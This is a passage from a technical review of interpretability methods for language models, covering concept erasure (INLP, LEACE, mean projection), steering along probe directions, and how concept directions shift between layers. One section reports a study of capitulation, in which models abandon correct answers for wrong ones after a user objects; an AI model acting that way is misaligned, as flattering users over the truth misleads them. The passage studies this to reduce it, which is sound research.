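| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of tweet | Author's race | Below 60% |

All the tasks have two classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. With κ at 0.5, accuracy collapsed for the synthetic dataset but not for the real ones.

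Stopping INLP early to preserve task accuracy can leave the classifier more sensitive to the concept than it was before removal. On the synthetic data with κ at 0.8, task accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing only a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. Retraining the output layer after every projection reduced this to about 10 points when accuracy first dropped. Even with retraining, accuracy eventually fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8, on all three datasets with reported results for this variant.

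This test is harsh because, with κ at 0.5, probes on the real-data activations scored about 50%, so there was hardly any concept to remove. With stronger correlations, the probes could do well only by using the task features, which INLP then removed. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about concepts that the activations represent strongly. Amnesic probing would still have given the wrong answer here, and the test is fair because the method has to work when a model doesn't use the concept.

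The team also studied adversarial removal, which trains the model to defeat a probe. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about κ, the accuracy expected if the concept were gone and the probe were using only the task label. But the classifier was still using the concept.

### Erasing the difference between averages

In *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Convex losses include the one used in logistic regression. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the predictor can only make a constant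 guess.

For a yes-or-no concept, it is therefore enough to remove the mean difference Δμ, whatever direction a trained probe prefers. Mean projection, an earlier method, does this with a single ordinary projection along Δμ. LEACE also removes it in one step, but changes the activations as little as possible on average. Its formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all texts. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated, and W⁺ reverses this. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the labels. For two classes and an invertible within-class covariance Σ, this simplifies to

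h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · Δμ)] Δμ, where w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

LEACE measures the concept with the Fisher discriminant and subtracts it along the difference between the class means. Haufe and colleagues call the first kind of direction a filter and the second a pattern. Projecting out a probe uses the filter both to measure the concept and to subtract it.

In the two-dimensional example with equal classes, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to its average. Both methods reduce the AUROC to 0.5 in one step and leave the second coordinate unchanged.

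Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by erasing gender from BERT's activations on short biographies. New logistic regression probes for gender then did no better than chance, while an occupation classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within each occupation, the classifier's success rate typically differed between women and men by 0.198 before the erasure and 0.084 after it. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

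### What equal averages leave behind

A classifier can still find a concept after LEACE. For example, suppose each comment has a toxicity coordinate and a politics coordinate, each equal to 1 or −1, and the two agree for 80% of comments. LEACE sets the toxicity coordinate to zero and subtracts 0.6 times its old value from the politics coordinate.

| Comment | Share of comments | Politics coordinate before | Politics coordinate after |
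|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, political | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Toxic, non-political | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Harmless, political | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Harmless, non-political | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

Toxic and harmless comments now both average zero, so logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight. Yet the rule "toxic if positive" is right for 80% of comments, and the coordinate's AUROC for toxicity is 0.64. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule's errors lie four times as far from zero as its correct answers, and convex losses penalise that distance while accuracy and AUROC do not. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. This may partly explain why Llorente-Saguer's new probes still beat chance after a mean difference is removed.

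The leak is worse among comments on the same topic. Among political comments, a value of 0.4 means the comment is toxic and 1.6 means it is harmless. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class of the main task. Leakage within occupations could explain why the gender gap came back when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier.

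The example also shows why LEACE cannot leave correlated features unchanged. Its guarantee requires that no coordinate covary with the toxicity label. The politics coordinate did, so LEACE had to change that coordinate. A later method, SPLINCE, gives the same guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label that the user chooses. It does not protect other correlated features in this way.

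The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. If harmless texts lie at 0 on some axis and toxic texts are split evenly between −2 and 2, both classes average zero, so LEACE changes nothing. An MLP block could still easily tell the classes apart and write the result to the residual stream in a form that a linear probe could detect. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information.

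Later layers seem to restore deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. They lost 17 to 46 points when the deletion was in a later layer. The same deletion can therefore look harmless in an early layer because the layers after it can restore the information.

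Belrose and colleagues use concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit LEACE one layer at a time, passing the edited activations forward before fitting the next layer, because each deletion changes what later layers receive. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions had no measurable effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so relying on that method alone would greatly overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech.

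Even LEACE's figures may be overestimates. Scrubbing raised Pythia-12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, but predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone would have given a loss of 2.66. Losing grammatical categories shouldn't make a model worse than this baseline, so some of the damage probably comes from feeding each layer activations unlike any in its training.

### Removal as a causal test

The choice of removal method can change the conclusion of an amnesic test. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment for parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the activations by 360 and still left the property detectable, while LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions to erase it. Removal did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE.

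Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the original tests with all the controls. Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after deleting the property, then its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
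|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property in two of the three tests, so those tests provide no evidence that BERT uses the property. The comparison could not have been informative, because INLP used 779 and 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions. That many random directions delete everything or nearly everything, while INLP's own directions probably overlap and leave a little more. Mean projection and LEACE deleted at most 45 directions. Deleting that many random directions did little damage, while deleting the properties had a clear effect. With these two methods, restoring the true labels also brought accuracy back to nearly 97% in every test, compared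 with only 87% for grammatical relations after INLP.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler. They caution that a few extreme activations can shift the averages, and so change the direction the method deletes.

Another way to judge a removal method is to measure the deletion itself. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate validation probes on BERT and used them to score each edit on completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity. The target property was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the property to preserve was the grammatical number of another nearby noun, such as "keys"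 in "the boy with the keys".

Canby and colleagues found that no method was reliable at every layer. Removal methods were less reliable at all layers than counterfactual edits, which change the activation from singular to plural instead of trying to erase the distinction. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on the verbs that BERT predicted. They conclude that removal may not be an effective way to test what information a model uses.

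That conclusion may be too broad. The removal methods they tested were INLP and RLACE, which searches for a small set of directions whose deletion defeats a linear predictor. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classes both as predictive methods, unlike methods such as LEACE, which use covariance. The validation probes may also be unreliable, because an edited activation may be unlike any in their training data.

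Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for toxicity, which steering cannot show. Steering can show that adding the direction is sufficient to make a model more toxic, but the model may never use that direction on its own. If toxicity drops after removal, that is good evidence that the direction is necessary, provided that removing random directions has no such effect and the model's other abilities survive. If toxicity does not drop, the model may not use the direction, or later layers may have restored what was removed. Training a new probe on a later layer can help distinguish these two cases.

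A third possibility is that the probe's direction mostly tracked something other than the concept. Suppose toxic comments in the training data score 1 higher than harmless ones on hostility and 3 higher on swearing. The mean difference, written as (hostility, swearing), is (1, 3), and projecting it out removes the entire average difference between the two classes. But a hostile comment without any swearing, at (1, 0), moves only to (0.9, −0.3) and keeps nine-tenths of its hostility. A friendly comment full of swearing, at (0, 3), moves to (−0.9, 0.3) and loses most of its swearing score. If the model's behaviour depends on hostility, removal would appear to fail on the first comment, even though the probe detected toxicity well on its own data.

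## Steering a model along a probe direction

Researchers can also steer a model with a probe's direction, adding a multiple α of it to the model's activations to make the output more or less toxic, truthful or positive. Many studies use one direction for both detection and steering, but the direction that best detects a concept is often not the best one for steering.

### Choosing a strength and measuring side effects

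The same α can be a strong push in one model and a negligible one in another. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore made the push proportional to the activation's length:

h′ = h + a|h|w

Here w has length 1, so a strength of a = 0.1 adds a vector a tenth as long as the activation. They applied the steering from the last token of the prompt onwards.

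Weak steering may have no noticeable effect, while strong steering damages the output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this damage by assuming that the output becomes less reliable as steering moves activations further from the region they normally occupy.

This makes directions hard to compare. Two pushes of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, and the more disruptive one may seem better just because it changes everything more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at an equal side effect, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on neutral text:

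K = the average over sentences x of Σ p₀(v|x) ln(p₀(v|x) / p₁(v|x))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p₀ is the model's probability that v comes next without steering, and p₁ is that probability with steering. K is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. If, for one sentence, the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and steering shifts these to 0.53 and 0.47, the divergence for that sentence is 0.0018. The neutral text was 200 sentences from Wikipedia.

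For each model and concept, they set the permitted side effect to the K that the mean difference produced at a = 0.1, or 0.01 for Gemma. These values were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028. They then tested every direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at that K. Lee and colleagues matched perplexity in their toxicity experiments for a similar reason.

Two directions with equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences may still disrupt other text to different degrees. For example, steering along one direction could garble answers to questions without affecting encyclopedia prose.

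### The best detector and the best push

Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the mean difference at a steering strength chosen by the researchers. Sadeghi and Becker cite two works that found the mean difference can steer better than a probe: the 2023 paper on inference-time intervention, a method for steering models towards truthful answers, and Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that the two kinds of direction can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when added to activations.

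Sadeghi and Becker instead asked where between the two each use works best. They tested the regularised family described earlier, which approaches the mean difference as λ grows, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how much steering changed the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

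Detection was best when λ was about one to three times the within-class variance τ. The table shows the effect of steering along three directions in the family, as a multiple of the effect of steering along the mean difference at the same K.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
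| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For truthfulness, steering along the best detector's direction had only a fifth to two-thirds of the effect of steering along the mean difference. The mean difference raised the margin by 0.33 to 0.60, which multiplies the true answer's likelihood relative to its strongest rival by about 1.4 to 1.8. In Gemma, it had this effect even though its AUROC was only 0.60, so a direction can steer the model and still be nearly useless for detection.

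The gap was smaller for sentiment. There, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either. But in every case, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection were.

To check other layers, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Their criterion allows the best ranges for the two uses to overlap, but the ranges were completely separate in 55 combinations. All 60 combinations come from only three models and two datasets, so they are far from 60 independent confirmations.

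The exact location of the best steering direction was much less stable. An intermediate direction chosen on one half of the held-out reviews beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% on the other half. But the probe's input included up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same short prompts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction was clearly better at some layers, but not at those used in the main experiment. It was also better in Llama and Qwen when the researchers rotated activations towards the direction instead of adding it. However, with intermediate directions, their rotation method may have shifted activations more on the questions than on neutral text.

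The evidence therefore supports starting with the mean difference for steering, but it does not identify a value of λ that works better in general. It covers only two concepts, neither of which was toxicity. It is also limited to likelihoods, so a direction that changes the margin may not change the model's answer.

### How noise cancellation becomes an unwanted push

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the best detector, (1, −0.8), uses the second coordinate only to cancel noise in the first. The −0.8 affects only the score during detection, but steering along this direction changes the activation itself. A push of length 1 raises the first coordinate by 0.78 and lowers the second by 0.62. Any later layer that uses the second coordinate will respond, even though that coordinate is unrelated to the concept. The two coordinates also normally rise and fall together, so moving them in opposite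 directions produces combinations that the model seldom encounters.

The same could happen with toxicity. Suppose sports fans swear a lot in harmless comments. A good probe might give sports talk a negative weight to avoid classifying these comments as toxic. Subtracting the probe direction to make the model less toxic would then push it towards sports talk.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of this explanation, in which only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Each direction's effect relative to the mean difference should then be

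(its strength at the permitted K / the mean difference's strength) × its cosine with the mean difference

Directions at the detector end of the family had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so 79% to 94% of the push's squared length was perpendicular to it. Pushes along these directions could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong before reaching the permitted side effect, but the extra strength did not make up for the poor alignment.

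The formula correctly predicted which directions would steer best in all six combinations of model and concept, but its estimates of the effect sizes were less accurate. For truthfulness at λ = τ, it predicted 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, where the measured effects were 0.21 and 0.25. In Gemma it predicted 0.33 against a measured 0.64, and it also underestimated the effects of the intermediate directions for sentiment. Some of the push outside the mean difference evidently steers the model too, so the mechanism explains the overall pattern better than the individual values.

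### When a readable concept does not respond to steering

A better direction will not help if no fixed steering vector can produce the desired change. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied multiple-choice medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B could usually answer but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu called these errors "overthinking" and required that the model answer the question correctly in at least six of ten attempts.

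A probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct attempts with 81.5% accuracy. Distinguishing them from other errors was much harder. Accuracy was 71.6%, while always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%. Liu then tried steering the model with 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength on 1,273 test questions, including mean differences, probe weights and steering at several layers at once. None significantly improved accuracy.

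The pushes were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs where Liu checked. They broke correct answers about as often as they fixed wrong ones, and some lowered accuracy overall. Adding the direction from incorrect towards correct attempts, averaged over three types of error, lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The overthinking probe's own direction gave a non-significant gain of 1.5 points at one strength and a loss of 3.8 points at twice that strength. Prompting did not help either, although it had outperformed all the steering methods in AxBench's tests on Gemma-2.

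Each of these tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting an improvement of 2.5 points, so the evidence for a real failure comes from all 29 combinations taken together. Because the combinations shared questions and used related vectors, they are weaker evidence than 29 independent experiments would be.

Erasing the overthinking direction also did harm. When Liu projected out the mean difference at layer 16, 131 wrong answers were corrected but 177 correct ones were lost, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The paper's abstract calls this method LEACE, but the experiment used ordinary mean projection. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Erasing ten random directions one at a time raised it by an average of 0.3 points, and none of them lowered it by more than 2.0. The damage was therefore specific to the overthinking direction. Liu acknowledges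 that the results fit two explanations. Either this direction overlaps with others that the model needs for medical reasoning, or the model needs this direction itself.

Liu reports almost no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering, though the paper gives no details of the calculation. A related probe was somewhat useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. If the model answered only the 60% of test questions on which this probe was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points.

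A small neural network trained to adjust the activations did raise accuracy, by 2.8 points. The network could change each activation differently, which suggests that making the same change to every activation was part of the problem. But the result needs replication, because the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar result for Ouro, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. On logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the final answer would be right. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently increased the number of correct answers. One used a trained component that earned higher rewards during training but did no better than a random direction on 12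 new tasks. The tests were so small that they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers one explanation for such failures. In its tests on 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, steering worked better where the vocabulary readout could already recover the concept from the activations. Adding a direction that has no coherent effect on token scores may not change the output usefully. This explanation fits the medical results, where none of the top ten tokens for the overthinking direction related to reasoning errors or medicine. It fits Sadeghi and Becker's results less well, because their effect on truthfulness was strongest around the middle of each model, where later layers still had a lot of processing to do, and almost vanished near the output.

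### Whether better detection predicts an effect

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) propose that accurate directions are more likely to affect behaviour. They studied capitulation, in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. For each model, they averaged the difference between activations before a switch and activations before the model stood firm, comparing only cases with the same question.

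The direction was projected out at every layer of three models instead of being added, and the models were then tested on new questions.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switched to a wrong answer, before removal | Change after removal, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

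Only the direction that best separated the two outcomes had a clear effect, and removing it prevented about a quarter of the switches. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects the model's behavior. They note that all three directions had passed a test with shuffled labels, so statistical significance alone would have been a poor way to predict which ones had an effect.

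Three directions from three different models are weak evidence for that rule. The interval for the smallest model includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may have mattered just as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The study also did not test removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B, which would have shown whether removing any direction makes that model stand firm more often. Detection quality alone cannot explain how well a direction steers, since Gemma's mean difference barely detected truthfulness but steered it well, while the medical probe reached 81.5% accuracy but did not produce useful steering.

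The evidence is stronger for using class separation to choose a layer than for using it to predict which prompts will respond to steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) found that layers where the two classes were well separated were usually good places to steer, with hallucination as the main exception. Its measure for predicting which prompts would respond worked on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model wrote freely.

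### Successful steering and its controls

Steering works for many behaviours. Lee and colleagues' subtractions made both of their models less toxic, though mostly by suppressing particular words. Liu used the same code that had failed on medical questions to steer Llama along a refusal direction, which raised refusals on 50 borderline prompts from four to nine at the best setting. Steering in the opposite direction did not reduce refusals, but the unsteered model had refused only four prompts.

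Liu suggests that refusal is easier to steer because the model decides once, at the start of its reply, while a medical answer depends on many steps of reasoning. Also, 88% of the overthinking direction's squared length lay along the direction common to the medical errors, compared with almost none of the refusal direction's. With only one steerable direction and one unsteerable one to compare, we can't tell which difference matters.

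In their last experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly. They separated uncertain errors, where the wrong answer changed between samples, from confident errors, where the model repeated the same one. The table shows the increase in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points, and includes a random direction with the same K.

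| Model | Uncertain errors, mean difference | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 |

Steering along a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In Qwen, this disturbance alone accounts for almost a third of the increase on uncertain errors. Steering along the probe direction corrected 3% to 11% of the few answers that the models got wrong at first but could get right in other samples. Random pushes corrected 6% to 9%, so there is no good evidence that steering helped the models retrieve the right fact.

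*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared mean-difference steering with three controls. The first matched the length of the steering vector, the second computed the direction from the same texts with shuffled labels, and the third matched the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Across 109 settings, the real directions shifted behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls produced shifts close to zero.

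A random direction can still be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered models with vectors meant to make them carry out a particular task. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.824, and four comparison vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three structured comparison vectors had larger effects than either, between 0.612 and 0.665. Tests of a toxicity direction should therefore compare it with directions for swearing, anger or informal style as well as with random ones.

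*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that its steering vectors worked on average but moved 29% to 43% of samples in the wrong direction. The vectors were more reliable when the activation differences between paired positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before steering the model.

### What a successful push proves

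If adding a probe direction makes a model's output more toxic and suitable controls do not, the direction can change the output. The model may not normally use that direction, though, because later layers may be responding to activations that no ordinary prompt would produce.

The size of the push affects what steering can show about a direction. Suppose activations on toxic and harmless prompts typically differ by 1 along some direction, but the output changes only after a push of 20. The direction would work for steering, but its natural variation would be too small to explain why some prompts produce toxic text. The steering vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* were much larger than the models' natural changes in activation. When the researchers kept the task the same but swapped its output labels, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but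 the effect of steering did not reverse. Steering had therefore pushed the models towards certain outputs without recreating the way they normally did the task.

Removal tests provide the missing evidence on whether a model needs a direction, with the limitations already described. Results from steering and removal can also be checked against each other. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that if removing their direction makes Qwen2.5-7B capitulate less, adding it should make the model capitulate more, but they have not tested this.

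## Why a concept's direction changes from layer to layer

A probe can learn a very different direction for toxicity at layer 15 than at layer 5, even if the component that layer 5 added to mark toxic comments hasn't changed. All layers write to one residual stream, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The direction learned at layer 15 depends on everything in the stream at that point, including what ten more layers have added.

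### New components and erased ones

For the mean difference, the change across a layer is a simple sum. Let Δ be the mean difference entering the layer, and let δ be the layer's average output on toxic texts minus its average output on harmless ones. The mean difference leaving the layer is

Δ′ = Δ + δ

The part of δ that lies along Δ changes only Δ's length, while the perpendicular part turns it. If δ is perpendicular to Δ and r times as long, the cosine between the old and new mean differences is 1/√(1 + r²). A perpendicular addition half as long as Δ therefore turns it by 27 degrees and gives a cosine of 0.89. If ten layers in a row each added a vector half as long as the current mean difference, perpendicular to the original Δ and to all earlier additions, the cosine between the first and last mean differences would be 0.33, even though no layer had removed anything.

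When a concept's direction changes between layers, the activations themselves may hardly change direction. Suppose a toxic text's activation has length 10 and the mean difference between toxic and non-toxic activations has length 1. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.5 to each turns the activation by about 3 degrees and the mean difference by about 27. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that activations at adjacent layers were fairly similar, and more so in larger models, but that doesn't show whether the directions of individual concepts are equally stable.

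Layers add a lot of new content. In the small 12-layer models described earlier, Oskin looked for the rotation that best mapped the activations at one layer onto those at a later one. Between layers 1 and 6, 81% of the later state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could produce, compared with 64% between layers 8 and 11.

Later layers also erase some of what earlier layers wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes this in a small model, where one component writes a vector to the stream, other components use it, and then another component reads it and writes its negative. The paper uses the projection ratio, x · b / |b|², to measure how much of a vector b remains in the stream x. If the stream contains b and nothing else along that direction, the ratio is 1, and a later output of −0.9b reduces it to 0.1. Erasure can rotate the mean difference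 even if no layer writes anything new about the concept. For example, if the mean difference is (2, 1) and a layer erases 90% of the first coordinate, it becomes (0.2, 1), a rotation of 52 degrees.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output in Llama-3.1-70B and the residual stream it is added to. They interpret a cosine near zero to mean that the layer is writing something new, a negative cosine to mean that it is erasing what is already there, and a positive cosine to mean that it is strengthening it. After some strengthening in the earliest layers, the other layers in the first half mostly erased and those in the second half mostly strengthened. Layers in the second half, except the last few, also changed the stream less. These results are averages over ten school mathematics problems.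 A negative cosine also doesn't rule out new writing, because a layer that erases one feature and writes a new one would also produce one.

### Information from other tokens

When a probe reads the last token, the concept's direction can also change because attention brings information about the earlier words to that token over several layers. For example, a full stop has the same embedding whether it ends a toxic comment or a harmless one, so any information about the earlier words has to come through attention.

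In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) measured this process using 136 mathematical concepts, such as rings and metric spaces. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and Gangloff ran them through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, a concept's vector was the average last-token activation on its texts minus the average over all concepts. At the embeddings, these vectors separated a concept's texts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.67 after one layer, then stayed between 0.72 and 0.79 from about a quarter of the way through each model until just before the end.

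Averaging over all the tokens gave very different results. The AUROC was already 0.90 or 0.91 at the embeddings, where the score depends only on word counts, so later layers improved it less, to between 0.95 and 0.97.

A baseline that used only vocabulary worked better still, with an AUROC of 0.98. Gangloff built it from the words and two-word phrases in each text, giving more weight to those that were rare in other texts. To test whether the concept vectors contained information beyond vocabulary, Gangloff compared texts that the baseline scored about equally. The last-token vectors still separated these with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64, but the small remaining differences in the baseline's scores separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.86. The vectors therefore carry some information that the word statistics lack, but they may largely reflect vocabulary. If such a vector changes direction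 between layers, part of the change may be in how the model encodes words.

### From the input to the next token

A model that processes an abusive message has to predict the text that follows, which may not be abusive. In a report, for example, the quoted message might be followed by a statement that the platform removed it. The features that represent abuse in the text can therefore differ from those that determine the next word.

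Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, approximated a model's MLP blocks with sparse features and traced which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next token. Many contributed to only one. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed that token on every prompt and left the probe's score at 101.8. Some separation was likely because Palit and colleagues chose each group for its link to one outcome and not the other. Some features contributed to both, and removing them lowered the probe's score by 66.0 and changed the next token on 38% of prompts.

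The balance between the two jobs shifts with depth. In Oskin's models, the MLP blocks' outputs were about 85 degrees away from the final prediction through most of the network, then moved to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers while Llama-3.1-70B processed the early part of a text. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on how it processed later tokens, except near the very top, so those layers seem mostly to refine the prediction for the current token. A toxicity direction fitted in an early layer is therefore likely to reflect what the text contains, while one fitted in a late layer is likely to reflect more of what the model is about to write. Because abuse is often followed by more abuse, labelled comments do little to separate the two.

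Oskin suggests that vectors in the middle of the network stay away from the output directions because attention averages vectors from many tokens, which would blur together any predictions they contained. In Oskin's experiment, turning the vectors that attention moves between tokens by 10 degrees towards the output directions raised the model's loss 64 times as much as turning them by 10 degrees in a random direction. Without the averaging across tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05.

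Gangloff's study compares two vectors for each concept. The concept vector is used to read the concept from the activations. The writing vector is the direction that, when added at a given layer, most increases the logit of the concept's name. Gangloff found it by measuring how small changes at that layer affect the final state, averaged over ordinary news texts. At the middle layers of two models, the median cosine between the two vectors for mathematical concepts was 0.01 to 0.02, about what unrelated directions would give. For 48 emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger.

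The table shows how often a concept vector in a 64-layer model was closer to the writing vector for its own name than to those for 11 other concepts. Guessing would give 0.08.

| Concepts | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mathematical, named by a common word | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Other mathematical | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

For mathematics, the two kinds of vector match well only near the output. Most mathematical names have several tokens, of which Gangloff used only the first, but single-token names gave a similar pattern. Gangloff's explanation is that an emotion affects the tone of the text that follows, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective such as "therefore", regardless of the topic. Toxicity also affects tone and wording, so it may behave more like an emotion, though the study did not test toxicity.

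### A growing stream

The residual stream vector also gets longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so its typical length is √L. A later layer needs an output about that long to overwrite what is already there. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes more generally that adding layer outputs tends to lengthen the stream unless they consistently oppose it.

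*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* reported in 2024 that the average length of residual stream vectors increased across layers, confirming an observation from the year before. Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grew rapidly in Llama-3.1-70B, while the layers' outputs grew more slowly. In Oskin's models, the stream grew by a factor of 1.59 between layers 1 and 6, and by a factor of 1.74 between layers 8 and 11.

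Growth in the residual stream's norm affects a concept's direction only indirectly, because multiplying every activation by the same number leaves directions unchanged. As the stream grows, a toxicity component of fixed length from an earlier layer makes up a smaller share of the normalised copy that each later block reads. Later layers have to write the concept again with a larger magnitude to keep it equally prominent, and they can use a different direction when they do.

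### Noise that turns a trained probe

A trained probe's direction can change from layer to layer even when the difference between the class means, Δμ, stays the same. The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, also depends on the within-class covariance, Σ, which later layers can change without changing the class means.

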